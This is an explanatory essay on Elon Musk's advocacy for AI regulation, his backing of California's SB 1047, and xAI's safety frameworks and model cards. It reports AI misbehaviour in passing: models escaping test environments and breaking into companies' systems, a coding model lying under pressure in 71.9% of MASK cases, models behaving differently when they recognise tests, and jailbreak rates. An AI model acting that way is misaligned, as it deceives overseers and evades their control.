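# Elon Musk on AI regulation: his calls for it, his support for SB 1047, and his conduct

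## Musk's public calls for AI regulation, 2017 to 2023

Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, has asked governments to regulate artificial intelligence since at least 2017. In March 2023 he signed an open letter that asked AI companies to halt their largest training runs. In August 2024 he endorsed SB 1047, a California bill that would have put legal duties on his own AI company. Critics say the company's safety record and his political dealings contradict those calls.

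Musk had a stake in the AI industry for most of this period. In December 2015 he co-founded OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT, as a non-profit. He left its board in February 2018, and OpenAI said his departure would prevent a conflict with Tesla's work on AI. In 2023 he founded a competitor, xAI, which makes the Grok models and now belongs to SpaceX.

Between 2017 and 2023, Musk called at different times for binding rules on AI, a voluntary halt, and an outside observer with no stated power to punish anyone. Binding rules are legal requirements backed by penalties, while a company can drop a voluntary promise, such as a pledge to test its models before release, whenever it wants.

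### The speech to the governors

On 15 July 2017, Musk took questions at the National Governors Association's summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. More than 30 governors attended the meeting, according to the association's *NGA Summer Meeting Highlights Innovation, International Collaboration*. AI took up a small part of the hour, and came up when Governor Brian Sandoval of Nevada asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

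Musk had already warned about AI in 2014, when he likened its developers to people summoning demons they think they can control, as KQED's *Elon Musk Warns Governors* notes. For Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the ‘Greatest Risk We Face’*, his 2017 warning stood out because he called so forcefully for government to step in. The main passage makes a coherent argument, and its wording is nearly the same in two transcripts, one from The Singju Post and one in e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*.

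Musk said that regulation is normally set up only after bad things happen, the public protests, and many years pass, and that companies object because they dislike being told what to do. He granted that this had been tolerable for car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food, because each harmed some people but did not threaten society as a whole. But he called AI "a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization", so he thought a government that waited for a disaster would act too late.

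Musk then addressed the complaint that regulation is a nuisance. He agreed that it is, and his own companies answer to the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). But hardly anyone, he said, would abolish the FAA and trust aircraft makers not to cut corners after a bad quarter. This is a good answer to a libertarian, but a weaker one to someone who doubts that anybody can write the rules yet. By Musk's own account, agencies are normally created after accidents, so they can learn from them. Their record shows that an industry can live with oversight, but it doesn't show whether an agency can write sensible rules before the first accident.

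Finally, Musk argued that competition keeps companies from being careful of their own accord. If your competitor is racing to build AI and you are not, he said, "they will crush you", and shareholders will want to know why you are slower. He concluded that a regulator has to tell every company to "pause and make sure this is safe".

The table shows two companies, A and B, that each choose either to pause for safety work or to race ahead. The numbers are invented, and higher numbers are better for the company.

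| What the companies do | No penalty | Penalty of 2 for racing |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | A 3, B 3 | A 3, B 3 |
| A races, B pauses | A 4, B 0 | A 2, B 0 |
| A pauses, B races | A 0, B 4 | A 0, B 2 |
| Both race | A 1, B 1 | A −1, B −1 |

With no penalty, if B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point whatever B does, and B faces the same payoffs, so both race and each gets 1 when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If each racer is fined 2, A gets 3 by pausing and 2 by racing when B pauses, and gets 0 by pausing and loses 1 by racing when B races. Pausing is then the better choice in both cases.

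Racing never gains a company more than one point, so an expected fine above 1 is enough to deter it. If the fine is 2, the regulator must catch racers more than half the time. The fine also has to apply to every company. If it applies only to A, then A pauses, B races, and A ends with 0, which is worse than the 1 it had with no law. Musk seems to have seen this, since he wanted regulators to act "for all the teams in the game".

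The table assumes that both companies do better when both pause. Someone who thinks that delay has serious drawbacks and that the danger is remote would replace the 3 in the top row with a lower number, and if that number is below 1, there is no dilemma. Much of the criticism that followed in effect argued that the number should be lower.

### The objections of 2017, and Musk's replies

The first objection came from Governor Doug Ducey of Arizona, a Republican who had cut regulations while in office. He said he was surprised that Musk wanted rules "before we know exactly what we're dealing with". Ducey argued that if people were told about a colourless, odourless, explosive gas, they would want to ban it, and then there would be no natural gas. He asked what rules Musk had in mind beyond "slow down".

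Musk answered that the first job was "insight". He said a government should set up an ordinary regulatory agency, have it find out what AI developers are doing, and only then write rules for public safety. He predicted that AI companies, "most of them, not mine", would "squawk" that regulation stifles innovation and drives business to China, and pointed out that Boeing had not moved there. The Register's *AI bots will kill us all!* (2017) mentions that he was still co-chairman of OpenAI at the time, so "mine" presumably included an AI laboratory. The aside is one of his few remarks that day that later events could test.

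Governor John Hickenlooper of Colorado was more receptive. In KPBS's *Musk's Warning Sparks Call For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2017), he also argued for acting early because regulating an industry once it has grown up "means taking away something from somebody who's already got it".

The roboticist Rodney Brooks raised Ducey's question more forcefully in an interview excerpted in *Rodney Brooks talking good sense about robots again* (2017). He argued that a regulation either changes something in the world or does nothing, and asked, "Tell me, what behavior do you want to change, Elon?" Musk had in effect told Ducey that he did not know yet, and that finding out was the agency's job. That position is defensible, but it means he had no rule to propose in 2017.

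Researchers mostly objected to the timing. *Artificial Intelligence Experts Respond to Elon Musk's Dire Warning for U.S. Governors* (Scharping, 2017) collected several responses. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales had surveyed 300 leading AI researchers, most of whom expected machines as smart as humans to take at least another 50 years. The writer Martin Ford accepted that the concern was legitimate but thought the danger was at least 30 to 50 years away, and warned that restrictions would make the United States lose its race with China. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, said "AI needs regulation like the Pacific ocean needs global warming" and called the subject a distraction from jobs and weapons.

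Yet Walsh agreed with Musk that governments should start regulating AI at once. He wanted rules for the "stupid AI" already in use, meaning biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and the harvesting of personal data, and he doubted that technology companies could regulate themselves. Several critics were thus mainly rejecting Musk's reason for regulation rather than regulation itself. Yann LeCun, then head of AI at Facebook, disputed that reason. He denied that intelligence brings a desire to dominate and tied that desire to testosterone, which machines lack.

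Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, argued against Musk's view by pointing to the benefits of AI. Vanian (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* that Zuckerberg, without naming Musk, used a live broadcast to call people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios" "pretty irresponsible". Zuckerberg also said that arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars, which International Business Times' *Billionaire bun fight* interpreted as a dig at Tesla. Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the matter with Zuckerberg, whose "understanding of the subject is limited", but did not address the point about lost benefits.

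Musk gave a fuller reply in early August, on a Tesla earnings call. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, printed it in full. Musk said he was not asking anyone to stop developing AI and that he expected great benefits from it. He wanted government first to gain insight, which he distinguished from oversight, and then to decide which rules fit. This is much milder than asking regulators to order every team to pause until the regulators are satisfied, though the two requests can be read as early and late stages of one plan.

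Other critics pointed to Musk's own cars. Brooks told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that he would rather discuss rules for their self-driving system, according to Axios' *Robotics experts dismiss Musk's call for AI regulation*. Ryan Calo, who works on robotics policy at the University of Washington, said in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems* that a person had already died in a self-driving car that Musk built.

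In Providence, Musk also asked some governors to lift laws that bar car makers from selling directly to customers, the Associated Press reported. Many states have such laws, which require car makers to sell through franchised dealers. Musk met privately with Governor John Bel Edwards of Louisiana, who had recently signed a law that Tesla said blocked its sales there. The subject also came up in his meetings with the governors of Rhode Island and Connecticut. He did not mention the dealer laws in his public remarks.

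Wanting fewer rules on car dealers and more on AI is consistent. Musk had said from the same stage that he opposed over-regulation and that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody goes back and kills them. But the episode shows that his views on car sales closely followed his commercial interest, which is a reason to ask where his interest lay on AI. That is hard to say for 2017, but the question had become much more pressing by 2023.

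### The pause letter

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* is an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It is dated 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter described current systems as "becoming human-competitive at general tasks", whereas six years earlier Walsh's researchers had estimated that human-level machines were half a century away.

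The letter called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. During it, laboratories and independent experts were to agree on shared safety protocols that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", with outside auditors checking compliance. Other AI work could continue.

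The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange the pause quickly. Over the longer run, it called for new regulatory authorities for AI, tracking of the most capable systems and of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, legal liability for harm, and public funding for safety research. These proposals were far more detailed than anything Musk told the governors, but the letter listed them without elaborating. It named no penalty, and its only threshold was "more powerful than GPT-4".

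Musk signed the letter as chief executive of SpaceX, Tesla and Twitter. More than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered it, and over 27,000 had signed by early May. One of them was Raja Chatila, a robotics researcher who in 2017 had responded to Musk's warning by saying that the pursuit of economic growth was the greater immediate risk.

He left out a fourth company, X.AI. He had registered it as a corporation in Nevada on 9 March, 13 days before the date on the letter, with himself as sole director, according to Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI*. The filing became public in mid-April, and IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) immediately contrasted it with his call for a pause. Silicon Republic relayed a report that he had bought 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that train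 large models, for a Twitter data centre. He announced the company in July under the name xAI.

At a conference that spring, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman said that Musk, "while signing that letter", was "trying to hire a whole team and stand up an AI effort", as quoted by Teslarati. Hoffman was not neutral, since he had invested early in OpenAI and co-founded another AI company, Inflection AI, which raised $1.3 billion that June. He also opposed the pause on its merits. In September he called it "foolish" and "anti-humanist", and argued that larger models could be more sophisticated and therefore safer (Prakash, 2023, *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman dismisses calls to halt AI development as ‘foolish’*).

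His charge still needs an answer because the dates are not in dispute. The suspicious reading is that a six-month halt on developing models above the level of GPT-4 would have barely affected a company with no model, and would have let it catch up while its rivals paused. The charitable reading follows from the 2017 speech. Someone who believes that no company can risk slowing down alone will ask for a rule that stops everyone and will race until it arrives. On that reading, Musk's behavior was consistent with the table.

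Both readings fit the timeline, and nothing Musk did that spring shows which is right. The omission is harder to excuse. Unlike Musk, Emad Mostaque of Stability AI and Connor Leahy of Conjecture signed under the names of the AI companies they ran, so readers could see what they stood to gain or lose.

In June 2023, at the VivaTech conference in France, Musk said of the letter, "I didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause", and explained that he had wanted to put his opinion on the record (Mollman, 2023, *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause*). This broadly fits his theory of the race, under which a voluntary pause would fail. It also means that he signed a request he expected to have no effect on anyone, including his own new company.

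Others doubted the pause for related reasons. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, called it "sort of a collective action problem", which is also Musk's diagnosis. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to warn about AI, thought a pause made no sense because the research would go ahead in China. Musk's point about Boeing does not answer that objection. That Boeing stayed in the United States shows that American firms will put up with American rules, but Hinton was worried about firms those rules never reach. This is the case in which the fine binds only A.

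### A referee

Musk called for an AI "referee" in the autumn of 2023. On 13 September he joined other technology executives, advocates and sceptics at a closed US Senate forum on AI. He told reporters afterwards that AI needs a regulator to see that companies act safely and in the public interest, just as sports are better with a referee who makes players keep to the rules. According to Fox Business' *Musk says AI industry needs a ‘referee’*, he envisaged a group forming to understand the situation and then proposing rules, industry objecting, some consensus emerging, and the result becoming law.

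Musk called for a referee again on 1 November, at the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, but this time with less power. The referee would be an independent third party that could observe the leading companies and "at least sound the alarm", James reported for Reuters. Musk said he did not know what fair rules would look like, and that "you've got to start with insight before you do oversight". He worried that governments would "jump the gun", according to Villegas (2023), in *Elon Musk calls for the AI summit to establish 'third-party referee'*. The next day, on stage with Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, he conceded that regulation "will be annoying" but called a referee a good thing, according to Seal (2023), in *Elon Musk says AI regulation ‘will be annoying’*.

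Musk held to the idea of insight first from his answer to Ducey to Bletchley Park, so he can fairly claim consistency. But the idea fits poorly with the race between companies, because an observer who can only raise the alarm can't impose a fine, and without a fine every number in the middle column of the table stays the same. Alarms might work indirectly, by frightening a legislature into acting. Musk told the governors that once there was awareness, people would be "extremely afraid, as they should be". Even then, a binding rule would be some years off, and the companies would keep racing in the meantime.

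Supporting AI regulation in general also required little commitment. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, asked everyone at the September forum whether government should have a role in overseeing AI. By his account every person raised a hand, in a group that included Zuckerberg, though Fortune (2023) found little consensus on what the rules should be. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told Communications Daily (2023) that executives support the concept of regulation but balk once they see a specific proposal. Musk had publicly called for regulation years before xAI existed, which counts against the idea that he invented the position to hobble his new company's rivals. But his speeches and signatures required very little of him, and none committed him to a particular rule that he might later have had to obey. SB 1047, which he endorsed nine months after Bletchley Park, did contain specific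 rules.

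## Musk's support for California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Rodney Brooks had asked Musk in 2017 which behaviour he wanted to change, and the bill would have given California a concrete answer. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), is more than 20 pages long.

### What the bill required

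The bill applied to "covered models", defined as those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for rented computing. It also applied to companies that further trained a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million doing so. From 2027, a state agency would have updated the operation thresholds every year, while the $100 million threshold would have risen only with inflation.

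The duties were meant to prevent "critical harm", which had four parts:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

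SB 1047's definition of critical harm excluded harm from a model repeating information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The bill mostly did not cover the biased algorithms and data harvesting that worried Toby Walsh in 2017.

Before training a covered model, a developer had to secure it against theft and misuse and be able to promptly shut down the model and every copy it controlled. The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request. Before release, it had to assess the model and keep a record of its tests that would let others repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable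 risk" of critical harm.

From January 2026 each developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year. The developer had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model or a model acting on its own in a way that raised the risk of critical harm. It could not silence or punish employees or contractors who reported a dangerous model to the state.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue developers that broke these rules. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have been up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. A company that only skipped its audit would not have faced this penalty, but the attorney general could have asked a court to order it to comply.

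Even the full fine for a first violation might not have stopped companies from racing, since a few months' lead over rivals may be worth more than a tenth of a model's computing costs. A court order was probably the stronger deterrent, because a judge could eliminate that lead by keeping the model off the market.

The bill set no pass mark for the tests and let each company write its own protocol. But a weak protocol would have been a legal risk, because a court deciding whether a company had taken reasonable care could have compared its protocol with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Much of the rest of the bill would have provided what Musk had called "insight", since the state would have learned what companies tested and what went wrong. The state could also have acted on what it learned, unlike the referee Musk described at Bletchley Park.

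### The post of 26 August 2024

Musk endorsed the bill on X on 26 August 2024, two days before the State Assembly voted on it. He called it "a tough call" that would "make some people upset", and then wrote, "I think California should probably pass the SB 1047 AI safety bill". According to TRT World's *Elon Musk urges California to pass bill requiring safety tests on AI*, he explained that he had advocated AI regulation for over 20 years, just as society regulates any product or technology that may endanger the public. He had made the same argument to the governors, using aircraft and drugs as examples.

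Business Insider's *Elon Musk says he's backing California's controversial AI bill* (2024) also quoted Musk as saying he was "just being consistent" with what he had been saying for 20 years. His best-known warnings go back only about ten years, to 2014. Musk's post backing the bill named none of its provisions, so readers could not tell which part made the call tough or whether he would have accepted a weaker version.

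The bill had divided the industry by then. OpenAI had come out against it the week before, arguing that such policy belonged at the federal level, Fortune (2024) reported. Former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, Representative Ro Khanna and San Francisco Mayor London Breed also opposed it, echoing the industry's fear that California would lose its lead in AI. Other opponents included the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Yann LeCun of Meta, who had disputed Musk's warning in 2017. A coalition of industry and advocacy groups that included the R Street Institute asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bill and called it "fundamentally flawed and mistargeted" even after recent changes, according to R Street's *Elon Musk, OpenAI, Anthropic differ on California’s AI safety bill*.

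Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI with a reputation for caution, gave the bill guarded support. Geoffrey Hinton supported it too, as Fortune noted, although he had thought the pause proposed in 2023 made no sense.

### Whether the bill would have reached xAI

*Elon Musk unexpectedly offers support for California's AI bill* (2024) reported that xAI would be subject to SB 1047's requirements.

The bill had separate rules for anyone who ran a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used to train large models in 2024, does about 10^15 a second, so 100,000 of them make such a cluster. Chips do not run at full speed throughout training. If they achieve 40% of it, the sums are:

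- 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second
- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^19) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Such a run uses about 69 million chip-hours, so it also costs more than $100 million if an H100 rents for more than about $1.44 an hour. At $2 an hour, the run would cost about $139 million.

Musk reportedly bought 10,000 graphics processors in 2023. Even if each had been as fast as an H100, they would have needed more than nine months to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. A young company could have trained its first models without being covered by the bill, but one that scaled up to 100,000 chips to keep pace with the leaders would have been covered within a month of starting a training run.

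Musk was therefore asking California to regulate his own company, xAI. In 2017 he had predicted that AI companies, "most of them, not mine", would object to regulation. OpenAI, which was partly his when he made that prediction, objected to SB 1047 in 2024.

### Why he might have backed it

Musk had pledged to move his business out of California, but the bill's wording counts against the suspicion that he was happy to see the state burden companies he was leaving behind. It defined a developer as any person or company that trains a covered model, without mentioning the location of its offices or computers. If California could apply the law to anyone doing business in the state, xAI would still have had to comply after moving its headquarters to Texas, for as long as it offered Grok to Californians. A company that trained its models elsewhere might have argued in court that California cannot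 regulate work done in another state. But OpenAI and Google could also train models elsewhere and make the same argument, so moving would have given xAI no particular advantage.

His quarrel with OpenAI is a more plausible motive. Musk was suing the company at the time over its move away from its non-profit beginnings. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

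The bill was a poor way to slow OpenAI down, though, because it put the same duties on xAI, and an audit or a compliance team tends to burden a smaller firm more. If xAI's protocol had been worse than OpenAI's, a court could have held the difference against xAI. Musk's post makes more sense as a way to embarrass OpenAI, which had just opposed a safety bill that he could endorse in two sentences. The post did not mention OpenAI, so the evidence for this motive is the timing and the lawsuit.

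There is more evidence for conviction, since Musk was calling for regulation before he founded xAI. The hedges in his post also count slightly in his favour, since someone who mainly wanted to embarrass a competitor had little reason to sound so unsure. But either motive could have led him to write the same post, and he may well have had both. His response to a similar bill that OpenAI did not oppose would be a better test, and California passed one a year later.

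### The veto and SB 53

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, Newsom objected that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. A small model making risky decisions would have escaped the bill, while a large one doing harmless work would have faced its full requirements. He was right about the small model. The state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million floor, so it could never have extended the bill to a cheap but dangerous model. The objection is weaker given the bill's aim, which was to reduce the risk of weapons and large cyberattacks. A developer knows how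 large a model will be before training it, but cannot know everything people will later do with it.

Wiener followed SB 1047 with SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. According to the United States Studies Centre, Wiener describes SB 1047 as a liability law and SB 53 as a transparency law. SB 53 requires developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and it protects whistleblowers (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026). GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains the reasoning behind the law, which relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives government bodies the power to check.

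Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying weakened even this bill. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made companies' risk assessments confidential for models they use only internally. A $1 million penalty is at most 1% of the cost of a training run that SB 1047 would have covered, which is very little compared with the gains from racing.

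Before SB 53 passed, OODA Loop named xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as companies it would cover. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and OpenAI and Meta gave it soft support while warning against a patchwork of state laws. But in November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* listed xAI as having "No public stance" on SB 53. The same list credits xAI with Musk's 2024 post on SB 1047, so it would presumably have counted a post by him on SB 53 too.

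Anyone who thought SB 1047 should pass had good reason to support SB 53, a milder bill from the same senator, but Musk was silent on it. His silence is weak evidence that he backed SB 1047 mainly to stand apart from OpenAI, because SB 53 offered much less of a contrast. He may instead have thought SB 53 too feeble to bother with, or his view of state regulation may have changed for other reasons, and xAI later sued over other state AI laws.

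### California's proposals of November 2026

Newsom later moved much closer to the bill he had vetoed. In September 2026, after AI models had escaped from test environments and broken into other companies' systems, he ordered state agencies to draft recommendations on outside audits and emergency shutdowns. The state published the recommendations on 18 November. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reported that the state's attorney general had sued OpenAI over one of these break-ins on 16 November.

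The table compares the recommendations with the two earlier bills. Its sources are the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and, for the reporting deadlines, Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | Proposals of November 2026 |
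|---|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Company writes its own protocol and must take reasonable care | Company writes and publishes its own framework | State sets baseline standards |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | No compulsory audit | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Company must be able to shut its models down | No such duty | Company must have a verified shutdown plan, and the state can order a shutdown in an emergency |
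| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks | Within 48 hours for most incidents, or 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks |

The proposals would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. SB 1047 addressed this only by requiring each developer to explain how its tests accounted for the risk that a model could be used to create another dangerous model.

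The legislature would have to turn these recommendations into law. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, said he would start working on this with legislators in January, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*. On 2 December, Wolffe (2026) reported in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* that Newsom planned an executive order to help agencies prepare for the new rules before they passed. On 7 December, lawmakers introduced a package that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, according to KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The moratorium is narrower than the pause Musk endorsed in 2023, but it would be legally binding.

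Neither Musk nor xAI appears to have taken a position on the November proposals, though these were less than three weeks old in early December. His August 2024 post therefore remains the clearest case of Musk backing specific binding rules that would have covered his own company. It is better evidence than his speeches because anyone can read the bill and work out what it would have required of xAI. But posting required little of him, and the bill was already nearing its final votes. After the veto, xAI never had to hire the auditor or write the protocol that SB 1047 would have required, and for the next year the company largely decided for itself how much safety testing to do and how much of it to publish.

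## How xAI has handled safety

Musk had endorsed SB 1047, which would have required safety tests, a published protocol and incident reports. xAI's conduct in 2025 shows how much of this it did voluntarily. SB 53 imposed milder requirements from January 2026. xAI renamed itself SpaceXAI in July 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026).

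### The safety framework

xAI's closest equivalent to SB 1047's protocol is its safety framework, a published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. In its *RMF Draft* (2025), dated 10 February, xAI promised an updated version within three months. The draft applied only to future models "not currently in development". xAI repeated both points in a version dated 20 February, so the update was due by 20 May at the latest.

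xAI (2025) finished the update on 20 August, three months late. It had released Grok 4, then its most capable model, in the meantime. If its engineers had started on Grok 4 by February, the draft did not cover it.

The August framework dealt with malicious use and loss of control. For malicious use, xAI worked with outside specialists to list the critical steps towards a biological or chemical weapon, such as getting around export controls or growing viruses in animal cells, and used filters to block help with them. To be released, a model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of lying under pressure. xAI set no numerical limit for cyberattacks. It relied on its models' ordinary refusals there, because outside testers had found the models less able than a human professional.

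xAI (2025) issued a new version on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and stated that it complied with that law. Both limits stayed. The company also adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, where its August version had focused on more than 100 deaths.

xAI (2026) dropped both numbers in the version of 30 June 2026. Under this version, xAI will release a model only if it judges the risks "acceptable", with a margin for safety. In other respects the new framework is stronger. It treats cyberattacks as a core risk, adds large-scale manipulation, promises a full assessment at least once a year and makes evaluation a condition of public release. There is also a case for judgement over a fixed score, since a company can train a model to pass one test. But SB 1047 called for protocols that outsiders could check, and an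 outsider can't check a model against the word "acceptable".

### The limit on lying

A model broke the second of the old limits within days. That limit addressed the danger of losing control. A model that deceives people could hide what it is doing from the developers who are supposed to correct it.

The test was MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge. Testers first ask a model a neutral question to find out what it believes. Then they pressure it to say something else, for example by telling it to speak for a company that the truth would embarrass. If the second answer contradicts the first, testers count this as a lie. If the model gives the same false answer both times, they count it as a mistake rather than a lie.

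To be fit for release, a model had to lie in fewer than half of the test cases. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, in which a model pursues dangerous aims of its own. That seems mostly right, because MASK chiefly measures whether a prompt can push a model into lying to a user, and a model hiding such aims might answer the test honestly. xAI acknowledged that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test.

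The week after it published the framework, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for writing software. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* noted in a postscript that the model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI did not directly acknowledge that this exceeded its own limit. It argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and that few people would use a coding tool as a general assistant. The second reason is weak, because a model that can write and run code has more ways to escape control than one that only chats.

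The framework did not require xAI to do anything after a failed test. It said the benefits of a release "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". SB 1047 would also have let xAI choose a lenient limit, but it would have required the company to follow its own written protocol for any model big enough to be covered.

xAI has since changed how it marks the test, and no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) the dishonesty rate is 1.9%, up from 0.67% for Grok 4.5. The change is sensible, since an actor reading a villain's lines isn't lying. It also makes the new scores impossible to compare with 71.9%, so they can't show how much more honest the models have become.

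### Model cards

A model card reports how a company tested a model and what it found. xAI unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that it came without a model card, which anyone could confirm. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called this "reckless", though he granted that Anthropic's release practices had problems too. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, another competitor, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible".

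Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. It had not yet published the results, so outsiders could not check his claim. xAI published them in its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), dated 20 August, the same day as the framework.

xAI published later cards much sooner. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) bears the model's release date, and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Grok 4.5 came out on 8 July 2026, as reported by Wheatley (2026), in *SpaceXAI's newest AI model Grok 4.5 dramatically undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI*. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* is dated 14 July.

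| Model | Release | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | None |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None, but disputed |

The last row is disputed because Forkast's *Grok 4.6 Matches GPT-5.6 Sol on Composite Intelligence* (2026) reported on 13 August that xAI had released a model without a card for the second time running. Either Forkast missed the card or xAI posted it later than the date on it.

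By then, SB 53 required a transparency report at or before the release of a new frontier model, according to the National Law Review. A late model card doesn't prove that xAI broke the law, because the company could have published the report separately.

The Grok 4.6 card is serious work. SpaceXAI gave outside testers a version without safeguards, and they confirmed the company's findings about the model's hacking ability. The model refused every dangerous request in the company's own biology and chemistry sets. The company also published less flattering results, including a rise from 1.5% to 3.9% in the success rate of one set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around the model's safeguards).

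But readers can't check one of the card's main safety claims. xAI wrote that Grok 4.6 scored below the framework's safety thresholds for dangerous knowledge, though the published framework it cites has no numerical thresholds. The model scored 67.4% on a test of practical virology, while expert virologists averaged about 22% when the test's designers gave it to them. xAI may have a good reason to consider that score safe, but readers would need to see the threshold to judge.

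Grok 4.7 followed on 21 September 2026 with new safeguards. According to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*, the company claimed record scores on two tests of whether a model blocks malicious requests, one for biology and one for hacking. The hacking test, HackerBench, is the company's own.

The biology test comes from an outside firm, LatchBio, which had already examined an updated version of Grok 4.6. LatchBio found that this version was the best it had tested at refusing disguised dangerous requests while still helping with routine research. SpaceXAI's *Biosecurity at the frontier* (2026) publicised this favourable result. The finding is the best outside evidence in xAI's favour, because biological weapons were among the harms SB 1047 was written to prevent. LatchBio also found the updated version much safer than earlier ones,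 so some of the improvement came after people were already using the model.

### Failures in use

On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI unveiled Grok 4, Grok's account on X posted antisemitic messages, including praise of Hitler. xAI blamed a code update that had led Grok to echo users' posts, including extremist ones, and said it had removed the faulty code. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* recounts that the company deleted the messages and apologised. Poland's digital affairs minister said he would report Grok to the European Commission, and a Turkish court ordered a block on some of Grok's posts after Grok generated insults about President Erdoğan.

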